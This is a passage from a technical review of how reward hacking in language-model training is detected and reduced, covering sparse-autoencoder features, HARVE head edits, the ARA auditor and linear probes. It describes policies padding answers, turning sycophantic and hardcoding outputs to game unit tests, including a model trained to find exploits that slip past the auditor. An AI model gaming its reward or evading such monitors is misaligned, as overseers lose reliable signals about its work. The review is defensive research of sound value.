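Yang and colleagues ran a related experiment on mathematics responses, changing only the final boxed answer. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard reward model and 29.1% for InfoRM. The results were similar when they replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. CausalRM was much more sensitive to correctness and less sensitive to length. However, the edit barely changed the length, so the experiment didn't test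 whether CausalRM rewards useful detail that makes a response longer.

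## Finding exploited features with sparse autoencoders and latent directions

ODIN, DIR and CausalRM all shape the reward model while it trains. Developers who already have a finished reward model can instead examine its latent representation to find which features raise its scores. If one of those features is padding or flattery, they can track it during a run or remove it from the reward. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for this. Some monitors on policy activations use them too, but a reward model is easier to analyse because its score is usually a simple function of the latent vector.

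### How a reward breaks down into features

A single entry of a latent vector may respond to many unrelated properties of the text, so the raw vector is hard to read. A sparse autoencoder rewrites it using a large dictionary of directions, called features, of which only a few should be active for any one input. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder adds the directions back up:

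h ≈ ĥ = Σ_i f_i d_i + b,

where h is the latent vector, f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its direction and b is a constant vector. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most activations at zero. In the TopK version, the encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero.

Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognizable property, such as "contains a refusal". The loss doesn't require this, so they check by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly or by having a language model describe those texts.

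The last layer of a reward model usually takes the dot product of h with a weight vector w and adds a constant. Substituting the autoencoder's version of h gives

reward = Σ_i f_i (w · d_i) + w · (h − ĥ) + constant.

Each feature therefore contributes its activation times w · d_i, which is the same for every response. Suppose the latent vector has two entries, w = (2, 1), the constants are zero, and three features are active:

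| Feature | Direction | Reward per unit of activation | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Restating the question | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rude tone | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The features add up to ĥ = (0.2, 1.6), which gives a reward of 2.0. If the real latent vector is h = (0.4, 1.5), the real reward is 2.3, and no feature accounts for the remaining 0.3. The reconstruction error (0.2, −0.1) has only 2% of the squared length of h but contributes 13% of the reward. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations very well and still fail to capture an exploit in its features.

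*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by adding λ(w · h − w · ĥ)² to the autoencoder's loss, which penalizes the part of the error that affects the reward. The paper doesn't report how much reward remains in the error. Developers can calculate w · (h − ĥ) for every response, so they could track it during a run. If its share of the reward grew, they would know that the listed features no longer explained the policy's gains.

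The sum is valid only for an autoencoder applied to the vector just before the linear head. If the autoencoder is applied to an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform its features nonlinearly. To measure a feature's effect there, one must change its activation and rerun the remaining layers.

### Building the features into the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the reconstruction error by using a reward model, SARM, that has no decoder. SARM cuts the language model off at its middle layer, passes the final token's activations through a pretrained sparse encoder, and applies a linear head directly to the feature activations. The reward is exactly Σ f_i w_i, where f_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its learned weight.

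They trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, using activations from the last token of each sentence because these tend to summarize the whole sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then froze the encoder and trained the lower layers and the head on the Skywork preference data.

GPT-4o labelled each feature based on the texts that activated it. A feature labelled as calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one labelled as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight. These labels are only approximate. The published examples for a positively weighted feature called "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions. If that line reliably activates the feature, a policy could earn reward by ending every answer with it.

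The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter reward model. SARM's score fell to 68.4 with a randomly initialized encoder of the same size, so the pretrained features seem to help. The reward is an exact sum of feature contributions, but the features may not be clean because training on preferences changes the activations that enter the frozen encoder.

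Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could change one preference without disturbing others. They picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the reward distribution for all other responses barely changed. This is encouraging evidence that such edits have few side effects, but the feature was desirable, and they didn't label any features as exploited or test SARM on hacked responses.

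### Features that separate chosen from rejected responses

The method for picking that safety feature comes from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*. They trained reward models from Llama-3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations three-quarters of the way through the network. For each feature, they computed

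s = (a_chosen − a_rejected) / (a_chosen + a_rejected + C),

where a_chosen and a_rejected are the feature's total activation on chosen and rejected responses. The constant C, the average of a_chosen + a_rejected over all features, stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 900 and 300 and C = 400, a feature scores 0.375.

GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that scored 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

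A relevant feature can still be easy to misread. GPT-4o described the top-ranked one as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its score is +0.59, so it was more active in the chosen responses, possibly because refusals often name the harm they refuse to assist with. A developer who saw only the label might have removed a feature that the reward model uses to recognize good refusals.

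To test the 32 features, Shi and colleagues altered the preference data. They measured how strongly each response expressed the safe features relative to the unsafe ones, and scored each pair by how much higher this measure was for the chosen response than for the rejected one. They then flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. They report that a small number of flips greatly lowered the safety score on RewardBench and barely affected the chat score. In a separate test, dropping the lowest-scoring pairs improved safety.

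These results suggest that the features identify pairs that help the reward model learn about safety. They don't show whether the model rewards any feature more than it should. The features that GPT-4o filtered out may be more useful for detecting hacking. Shi and colleagues use the filter to remove patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety, which would include artifacts such as length.

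### Comparing hacked reasoning steps with the rest

Song, Song and colleagues (2025) use labelled examples of hacking in *Causal Reward Adjustment* to study process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a maths problem. A search algorithm generates several possible next steps and keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. They label a step as hacked if it is mathematically wrong but receives a high score, and as normal otherwise.

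They trained one autoencoder per layer of two 7-billion-parameter reward models, using more than 190,000 reasoning steps. For each feature, they computed a t-statistic, the difference in mean activation between hacked and normal steps divided by its standard error. They selected features with a t-statistic above 4 or below −4.

This comparison can select the wrong features. All hacked steps have high scores, but the normal group includes many low-scoring ones. A feature that raises the score of right and wrong steps equally will therefore be more common in the hacked group. Comparing hacked steps with correct steps that received similar scores would be better. Accepting values below −4 is also risky, because a feature that marks sound algebra should be less active in wrong steps. With 2,000 steps in each group, a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations passes the threshold.

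The quality of the labels also matters. In one of the paper's examples of hacking, the commentary describes a sign error that doesn't appear in the printed solution. The solution reaches −256, which the commentary gives as the correct answer.

Once they have the features, Song and colleagues correct the score with a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment:

adjusted score = Σ_z P(z) × (score with the feature set to z),

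where P(z) is how often the feature takes the value z across all steps. Suppose a feature is at 0 in 70% of steps, at 1 in 20% and at 2 in 10%, and the reward model would give a particular step 0.60, 0.80 or 0.90 at those values. If the feature is actually at 2, the step's score falls from 0.90 to 0.67. A step with the feature at 0 and the same three possible scores would rise from 0.60 to 0.67.

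Backdoor adjustment is designed for a confounder, a variable that influences both the reasoning step and its label. The reward model computes the activations from the step, so they are effects of the step. In practice, the method replaces each selected feature's activation with a range of typical values, whether or not that feature was exploited.

The adjustment raised average accuracy across three policy models and two reward models from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of policy model, reward model and benchmark. Song and colleagues say that 49.5% of the errors in their experiments involved reward hacking. If the same share applies to MATH, about 21% of problems had errors involving hacking before the adjustment. The net gain on MATH was only 2.9 points, but some of those problems may have had no correct solution among the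 candidates, in which case reranking could not have fixed them.

They also checked whether the intervention harmed normal steps. It lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and had little effect on normal ones, while changing random features had almost no effect on either. In their example search, a wrong step's score fell from 0.813 to 0.618, but the other scores generally fell too. Lower scores are harmless if good steps still rank above bad ones, and the higher accuracy suggests that they usually did.

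These autoencoders are not very sparse. In the middle layer of one reward model, about 3,600 features were active on average, compared with at most 64 in SAFER. Nobody could realistically audit a score that depends on thousands of features, although the correction can work without being readable.

### Reconstructing the reward behind a trained policy

IR3 starts from a trained policy and the SFT model, so it works even when the original reward model is unavailable. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues take one response from the policy and four from the SFT model, then train a new network to give the policy's response the highest score. If the network scores the policy's response 2.0 and the other four 0, the probability it assigns to the policy's response is e²/(e² + 4), or about 0.65.

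With enough data, this training makes the network's score approach

R(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

The log ratio's average is the KL divergence, so IR3 effectively breaks the policy's drift down into features. Like KL divergence, it can't show whether the policy has improved. IR3 would also reconstruct a reward for a policy trained on the true preference, and all the features in that reward could be legitimate.

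Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on policies trained from Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the original policies, close to the 50% expected from identical policies.

To find the exploited features, they use 100 to 500 examples of a known kind of hacking. They score each feature by taking its average contribution to the reward on those examples, subtracting its average in the autoencoder's training data, and dividing by its standard deviation there. They flag the feature if the score exceeds 2 and its average contribution on the hacked examples is positive. For example, a restatement feature that averages 0.50 on the hacked examples and 0.10 in the training data, with a standard deviation of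 0.15, scores 2.7 and is flagged. A helpfulness feature that averages 1.00 on the hacked examples and 0.90 in the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.40, scores 0.25 and is not flagged.

This test flagged 22 features for length bias and 19 for excessive caution. GPT-4o's labels for the length features fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The caution features covered refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The total contribution of the flagged features then serves as a detector for individual responses. The table gives the detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hacked response above a randomly chosen unhacked one, where guessing would give 0.50.

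| Type of hacking | Flagged features | Proxy reward | Simple heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated overoptimization | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Length bias | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The flagged features clearly beat both alternatives. Beigi and colleagues also claim precision above 90% in their abstract, but that figure isn't in any of their tables. They don't explain how they chose the unhacked responses. If most of those were short or low-scoring, the test was much easier than separating a padded answer from a long answer that users liked. Their method for flagging features has the same weakness as Song and colleagues' t-test, because it compares high-reward hacked examples with general text instead of with good high-reward responses.

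They then trained the policies further with the flagged contributions subtracted from the reward. This raised the gold score in the simulation from 3.52 to 4.38, compared with 3.95 for InfoRM. It also lowered refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. Comparing the two refusal rates is a good check for damage, since teaching the policy to refuse less across the board would have lowered both.

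### Removing a hacking subspace from the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) estimates directions from pairs of good and hacked responses, without an autoencoder. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 such pairs. Of these, 784 cover law, policy and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good response to introduce one flaw, such as a made-up citation, while keeping its length and structure. Two of the eight reward models tested gave the higher score to the response with the made-up citation more often than to the good one.

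For each reward model, they choose the three or four kinds of flaw that it handles worst. They take the training pairs where it preferred the hacked response, subtract the good response's latent vector from the hacked one's, and average the differences. The average gives one direction per flaw, and the directions together span a hacking subspace. HARVE then edits the head:

w_new = w − αPw,

where Pw is the part of w that lies in the subspace, and α sets the strength of the edit. Setting α to 1 removes that part, so differences within the subspace no longer affect the score. A higher value reverses it, so the reward model penalizes what it used to reward. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model, and all eight values are above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50.

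Reversing the preference can harm good responses. In the earlier example, suppose the subspace consists only of the direction for restating the question. A good answer that restates the question has the latent vector (1.2, 1.5), and a mediocre answer that doesn't has (0.6, 0).

| α | Edited head | Good answer | Mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 3.90 | 1.20 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2.40 | 1.20 |
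| 2.5 | (2, −1.5) | 0.15 | 1.20 |

The next table shows how often four of the eight reward models preferred the good response before and after the edit, with averages over all eight. In RM-Bench hard, the correct response is plainer than the wrong one.

| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% | 44.4% → 65.1% |
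| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% | 53.0% → 56.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% | 54.7% → 61.2% |
| InternLM2-reward-20B | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% | 62.7% → 63.8% |
| Average of eight | | 62.3% → 86.2% | 79.9% → 80.9% | 56.4% → 61.7% |

The gains on targeted flaws are large, even though some directions come from only three training pairs. Fine-tuning on the same pairs, mixed with five times as many general ones, raised the average only to 69.6%. The edit also improved results for six of the eight models on off-topic answers, which no direction targeted. These answers came from a different dataset, so the edit must have captured more than GPT-5-mini's writing style.

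*HARVE* says that all eight models improved on the other flaws, but its results show small declines for three of the models. Declines in single domains were sometimes larger. GRM's accuracy on the maths part of RM-Bench fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, and the smallest Skywork model's accuracy on code fell from 44.2% to 37.1%.

RM-Bench is also a weaker check for damage than it appears. Liu and colleagues chose α partly based on RM-Bench results, and they report only the hard comparisons. The missing results matter because a reward model that learned to penalize polish would improve on the hard comparisons even if it became worse at recognizing correct, polished answers. DIR's stronger length penalty had a similar effect.

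Liu and colleagues also argue that hacking comes from interacting directions rather than a single stylistic feature. They split each hacking direction into a part shared with general style and a part specific to the flaw. Accuracy on targeted flaws fell by 0.8 points when they removed only the style part, rose by 5.3 when they removed only the flaw-specific part, and rose by 16.7 when they removed the full direction.

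The difference can arise without any interaction between the two parts, because a pair counts as correct only when the good response scores higher. Suppose the hacked response leads by 1.0, and removing either part reduces that lead by 0.6. Removing one part doesn't change the ranking, but removing both reduces the lead by 1.2, the sum of the separate effects, and puts the good response ahead by 0.2.

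HARVE could also serve as a detector. The difference between a response's original and edited scores shows how much the hacking subspace raised its score, and a rise in this difference during training would be a possible sign of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested the edited reward models in reinforcement learning.

### When good responses share the feature

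IR3 and HARVE treat caution in opposite ways. IR3 treats unnecessary caveats and hedging as signs of hacking. HARVE counts hedge stripping as a flaw, meaning the removal of words such as "likely" and "generally" from a legal answer that needs them. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the good response in only 21.4% of the pairs testing this flaw, so it already under-rewarded justified caution. Removing the reward for hedging could make that worse.

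If a single feature represents hedging and each unit of it adds a fixed amount to the reward, hedging raises the reward equally whether or not the claim is uncertain. The reward model can treat the two cases differently only if other features distinguish them, such as one for caveats the question calls for and another for stock disclaimers. A larger dictionary might learn this distinction, but training doesn't guarantee it.

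Shi and colleagues argue that SAFER limits the problem because it looks for differences between chosen and rejected responses, so a feature active in both contributes little. That works when good and bad uses are about equally common in the data, but their frequencies change during reinforcement learning. Suppose a feature is active in 80% of hacked responses and 10% of good ones. Early in a run, when 2% of responses are hacked, most responses with the feature are still good, so removing its reward would mostly affect good responses. Once half the responses are hacked, the same edit would mostly affect hacked ones.

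One could measure the damage directly by collecting good responses in which the flagged feature is active and checking whether the edited reward model still prefers them to worse responses without it. For a hedging feature, these would be responses with necessary caveats, and for a length feature, responses with useful detail. IR3's check on refusals of harmful requests comes closest to this test, because the refusals are a legitimate use of the features IR3 penalizes. A general benchmark can miss this damage if it contains few such responses.

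### Hacks that nobody has labelled

Causal Reward Adjustment, IR3 and HARVE all need examples of the hacking they are meant to find. A few examples can be enough, but someone must have noticed the problem first. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits IR3 on unanticipated hacks. Examples of one hack may not help much with finding another, since Beigi and colleagues report that only about 10% of the features for length bias and excessive caution overlapped.

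A developer without examples could rank features by how much their contribution to the reward has risen since the SFT model. Suppose the mean reward has risen by 1.5, of which 0.7 comes from a feature for formal citations and 0.5 from one for correct arithmetic. The developer would know which responses to read first, but would still have to check whether the citations are real, because a real source and a fabricated one may well activate the same feature.

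The dictionary may also lack a feature for the exploit. Zhang and colleagues trained SARM's autoencoder on web text, while Song and colleagues used ordinary solutions to maths problems. A policy under heavy optimization can produce text that is rare in both datasets. With a decoder, some of the reward for that text may end up in the reconstruction error, which developers can measure. SARM has no such error term, so it attributes all the reward to existing features, even if their labels don't describe the text.

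## Training a classifier on the reward model's representations

Causal Reward Adjustment, IR3 and HARVE all start from existing hacked examples. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARA, a method that generates its own. ARA trains one model to exploit the reward model and a second, the auditor, to recognize the exploits from the reward model's latent representation.

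The auditor learns a boundary between genuine and exploitative responses, so it doesn't rely on exploits being outliers. In principle, it can accept a good response that is unusual and reject an exploit that looks ordinary, but whether it does depends on its training examples.

### Choosing the training examples

The auditor is a small neural network that takes the activations just before the reward head as input and outputs A, the estimated probability that a response is genuine. Its positive examples are preferred responses from the preference data, which Beigi and colleagues check against task metrics. Its negative examples come from the Hacker, a copy of the SFT model that they train with reinforcement learning to find high-scoring exploits. The Hacker also trains against the auditor, which pushes it towards exploits that the auditor misses.

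Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good, and labelling them as exploits would mislead the auditor. Beigi and colleagues therefore select negatives with the score

S = (1 − C) G.

G, the excess proxy reward, is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap in score between the preferred and rejected responses. It is zero if the Hacker's response doesn't outscore the preferred one. C compares the direction in latent space from the rejected response to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's. It is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. A high S therefore means that the Hacker's response gained reward in a different way from the preferred one.

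Suppose the latent vector has three numbers, for accuracy, length and useful warnings, and the reward is accuracy plus half the length score plus half the warnings score. The last three rows are possible Hacker responses.

| Response | Latent vector | Reward | C | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | (1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | | | |
| Preferred | (2, 1, 0) | 2.5 | | | |
| More accurate | (3, 1, 0) | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
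| Padded | (1, 5, 0) | 3.5 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accurate, with useful warnings | (2, 1, 4) | 4.5 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The filter handles the first two Hacker responses correctly. The third is better than the preferred response, but it improves in a direction this pair doesn't contain, so it gets the highest S. Any threshold that selects the padded answer as a negative would also select this one. An auditor trained on many such examples would learn to treat useful warnings as a sign of exploitation.

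The filter can also make the opposite mistake. If the preferred response had been longer instead of more accurate, at (1, 2, 0), the preference direction would point towards length. The padded response would then have C = 1 and S = 0, and the filter would ignore it however high it scored. This weakness is serious for detecting length bias, because reward models learn that bias from pairs in which the longer response won.

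In a real latent space with thousands of dimensions, C may not discriminate well. Three responses that differ in unrelated ways form roughly an equilateral triangle, so the angle at the rejected response is about 60 degrees and C is about 0.5. If most Hacker responses are like this, S is about half of G, and the filter mostly selects for high reward.

Like the monitors on policy activations described earlier, the auditor could score well just by detecting the style of a heavily trained policy, because its negatives all come from the Hacker and its positives from a dataset. Beigi and colleagues draw the prompts for both groups from the same distribution, but that doesn't remove differences in style between the responses.

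### Gating the reward

In ARA's second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a new policy from the SFT model using

gated reward = R × A^γ,

where R is the proxy reward and γ controls how severely the auditor's doubts reduce it. They use γ = 2 for sycophancy and length, and γ = 3 for code. With γ = 2, a response with a proxy reward of 0.9 keeps 0.73 if A is 0.9, but only 0.04 if A is 0.2.

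This works only when R is positive. Suppose a genuine response has R = 2 and A = 0.9, and an exploit has R = 3 and A = 0.5. With γ = 2, their gated rewards are 1.62 and 0.75, so the policy learns to prefer the genuine response. If we subtract 4 from both proxy rewards, which preserves their ranking, the gated rewards become −1.62 and −0.25. The exploit now earns more, and its low A raises its reward from −1 to −0.25 instead of lowering it.

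Preference labels determine rewards only up to an additive constant, so a reward model's raw scores can easily be negative. Beigi and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the rewards they report seem to lie between 0 and 1, which would avoid the problem. A developer with raw scores should rescale them first, or subtract a penalty for suspected exploits instead of multiplying.

False alarms can do harm even when all rewards are positive. An excellent answer with R = 0.95 and A = 0.5 receives 0.24, while an ordinary one with R = 0.6 and A = 0.9 receives 0.49, so the policy learns to avoid the better answer. In practice, moderate gating seems to have helped more than it hurt. Beigi and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 8, and task performance improved as γ rose from 0 to the values they chose.

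### Results on sycophancy, length and code

The sycophancy test measures how often a policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. For length, Beigi and colleagues report the average length of summaries and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. For code, GPT-4 judges how often a solution games the visible unit tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs. Pass@1 is the share of problems for which the policy's first solution passes hidden tests.

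The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The "retrained reward model" row is for a policy trained against a reward model that Beigi and colleagues had fine-tuned on the Hacker's exploits.

| | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Code gaming | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 22.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 24.1 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
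| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 23.8 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 25.0 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The code result is the most convincing, because the hidden tests measure quality without relying on a reward model or a language-model judge. Code gaming fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, while Pass@1 rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. If ARA had merely kept the policy closer to the SFT model, Pass@1 should have fallen towards that model's 31.6%. The policy trained with ARA still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the SFT model.

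ARA's sycophancy rate was close to the SFT model's, and ARA kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. An auditor that flagged everything new would have made that gain difficult to keep. The results for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B were similar. In all nine combinations of model and task, ARA's policy hacked less than the policies from the other reinforcement learning methods, including ODIN and InfoRM.

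### Auditing compared with retraining

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's examples, without the auditor, achieved 79% of ARA's reduction in sycophancy, 85% of its reduction in length and 64% of its reduction in code gaming. Anyone who has the exploits can therefore get most of the reduction by fine-tuning on them.

But retraining also lowered helpfulness by almost nine points compared with PPO, while ARA lowered it by less than one. The auditor's clearest advantage is therefore that it keeps legitimate gains. Liu and colleagues' comparison of HARVE with fine-tuning also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning makes poor use of hacked examples.

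Beigi and colleagues also compared ARA with Adv-RM, which looks for exploits by measuring how much several reward models disagree about the same response. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures this disagreement as the standard deviation of their scores. High disagreement suggests that the response is unlike the training data. Adv-RM's policy kept more helpfulness than the policy from the retrained reward model, but it was more sycophantic (47.6%) and gamed more tests (36.4%). Beigi and colleagues argue that disagreement misses exploits that all the reward models learned from the same biased data.

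### The auditor's accuracy

To test the auditor itself, Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 known exploits, all with proxy rewards above 0.85. The two groups had similar average proxy rewards, 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor's average estimate that a response was genuine was 0.82 for the genuine responses and 0.19 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

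Because the rewards are matched, the auditor can't succeed by detecting a high score. This avoids a weakness in how IR3 and Causal Reward Adjustment select features. However, the genuine responses came from the same source as the auditor's positive examples, so the test can't measure how often the auditor flags improvements produced by reinforcement learning.

Beigi and colleagues report false positive rates of 4.4% to 6.8% for the auditor and false negative rates of 5.2% to 8.6%. These are hard to reconcile with their AUROC values of 0.79 to 0.84. Even at the highest of those error rates, the auditor would correctly classify both members of a genuine–exploit pair at least 85% of the time (0.932 × 0.914). It would rank all of those pairs correctly, so its AUROC would have to be at least 0.85. The two sets of figures can't describe the same test data, and a developer would be safer planning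 for the weaker performance that the AUROC values imply.

Small differences in detection had large effects on training. The auditor's loss combines an ordinary classification term with a contrastive term, which pulls examples with the same label together in the auditor's internal representation and pushes the two classes apart. The table shows the average AUROC and the rate of code gaming after training with each version of the loss.

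| Auditor | Average AUROC | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.82 | 18.4% |
| Classification loss only | 0.76 | 26.2% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.73 | 34.8% |
| No trainable representation of its own | 0.70 | 42.6% |

Even the version trained only for classification led to less gaming than the retrained reward model. The last version did only slightly better than a KL penalty, which reduced gaming to 43.7%. The weight on the contrastive term also needs tuning, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased gaming to 33.8%, worse than leaving the term out.

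Code gaming also required the largest auditor. Performance levelled off at about 25 million parameters for length, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that manipulating tests is subtler than padding responses.

### Transfer between kinds of hacking

An auditor is most useful if it also detects exploits it wasn't trained on. Beigi and colleagues trained auditors on one kind of hacking and measured their AUROC on each of the three kinds.

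| Training examples | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

A classifier trained on either sycophantic or overlong responses detected the other kind well, but transfer between either kind and code gaming was close to chance. In a two-dimensional plot of the reward model's activations, sycophantic and overlong responses occupied nearly the same region, while code gaming formed a separate cluster nearby.

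Hacking generalized across exploits better than detection did. Training the Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. A policy that learns one exploit may therefore also learn another that the auditor can barely detect.

Beigi and colleagues report that mitigation also transfers between types of reward hacking. With Llama-2-7B, an auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. But a KL penalty alone reduced it to about 48%, so the auditor may have helped by restraining the policy in general rather than by detecting hacking. The transfer from length to sycophancy is harder to explain that way, because the auditor reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, while the KL penalty reduced it only to about 58%.

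A single auditor trained on all three kinds of hacking worked nearly as well as a separate auditor for each, so one may be enough for known exploits. But transfer to code was poor, so there is little reason to expect this auditor to catch an unrelated exploit such as fabricated citations.

### Linear probes for named biases

A linear probe is a simpler supervised detector, which computes a weighted sum of the activations. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained one on a reward model's activations to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers. They subtracted its output from the reward:

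new reward = R − λ × sycophancy score.

Subtracting the penalty works whether the reward R is positive or negative. The penalty is λ times the sycophancy score. They set λ so that the penalty's standard deviation across responses to the same prompt was 75% of the reward's. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.8 for the reward and 3.0 for the sycophancy score, λ is 0.75 × 0.8 / 3.0 = 0.2.

For their main test, they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. The poem was the same in both cases, so more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it was a sign of sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses with the original reward increased this difference in feedback, and using the penalized reward reduced it. They didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning, which can optimize much harder against a probe.

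Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used probes to remove information from the latent vector instead of adding a penalty. For each bias, they wrote pairs of responses that differed in one respect, such as whether the answer began with an expression of doubt. They averaged the latent vectors on each side, took the difference as the bias direction p (scaled to length 1), and replaced each latent vector h with

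h − (p · h) p.

With a linear reward head, this has the same effect as HARVE's edit at α = 1. The main difference is that HARVE contrasts good responses with hacked ones that the reward model scored higher. Liu and colleagues found that using only these pairs, instead of all pairs, raised the average cosine between the hacking direction and the reward head from −0.05 to 0.24. A positive value was guaranteed, because the hacked response has the higher reward in every selected pair, but they see the result as evidence that these pairs isolate the right direction.

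Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that length bias can favour either long or short answers. They compared wrong and correct answers to maths problems, in concise versions averaging 171 words and verbose versions averaging 477. An older reward model scored verbose answers higher, but several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. A detector that looks only for unearned reward for length would miss this penalty. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers in both cases without reducing accuracy on the concise ones.

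Fein and colleagues' results on hedging bear on whether one can remove a feature without harming its good uses. All five reward models scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer. After they removed the hedging direction, the models scored direct answers higher on questions where the models had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had ranked them wrongly. The edit applied equally to every response, but the edited models still rewarded hedging where their rankings were unreliable.

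This treatment did not work well on sycophancy or on a preference for the style of particular language models. That is consistent with Papadatos and Freedman's result, because a probe can detect sycophancy if one direction carries enough information about it, whereas removing sycophancy requires finding every direction through which it affects the reward. The difficulty of removing these biases is also a reason to use a nonlinear classifier, such as ARA's auditor, for biases of this kind.

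A correction that reduces a reward model's bias may not improve the policy's choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) applied Fein and colleagues' method to five reward models and found that it weakened the link between length and reward in all of them. Responses chosen with the corrected rewards were better for four models, as measured by a length-adjusted win rate. For the fifth, the win rate was 46.2%, below the 50% expected if the correction made no difference.

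These detectors could also be useful during training, but there is less evidence for that. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to detect unreliable preferences, but leaves monitoring them during reinforcement learning to future work. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained a classifier on activations from two fine-tuned versions of each policy model, one benign and one trained entirely on reward-hacking examples, then tested it on models whose fine-tuning data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. This is a useful test of whether the classifier can detect weaker hacking, but the benign version was fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data, not trained with reinforcement learning that improved its answers.

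## How the detectors are tested, and against what ground truth

Measuring a detector's error rate requires knowing which responses are hacked. Nobody knows this for ordinary language-model outputs, so researchers use substitutes: a gold reward model in simulation, GPT-4 given a list of symptoms, win rates judged by a model, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Each substitute misses some kinds of hacking, which can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

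### Gold reward models in simulation

A gold reward model can score any number of responses, so it can identify both hacked responses and legitimate improvements that a detector flags by mistake. The other substitutes mostly identify hacking and treat every other response as normal, whether or not it improved.

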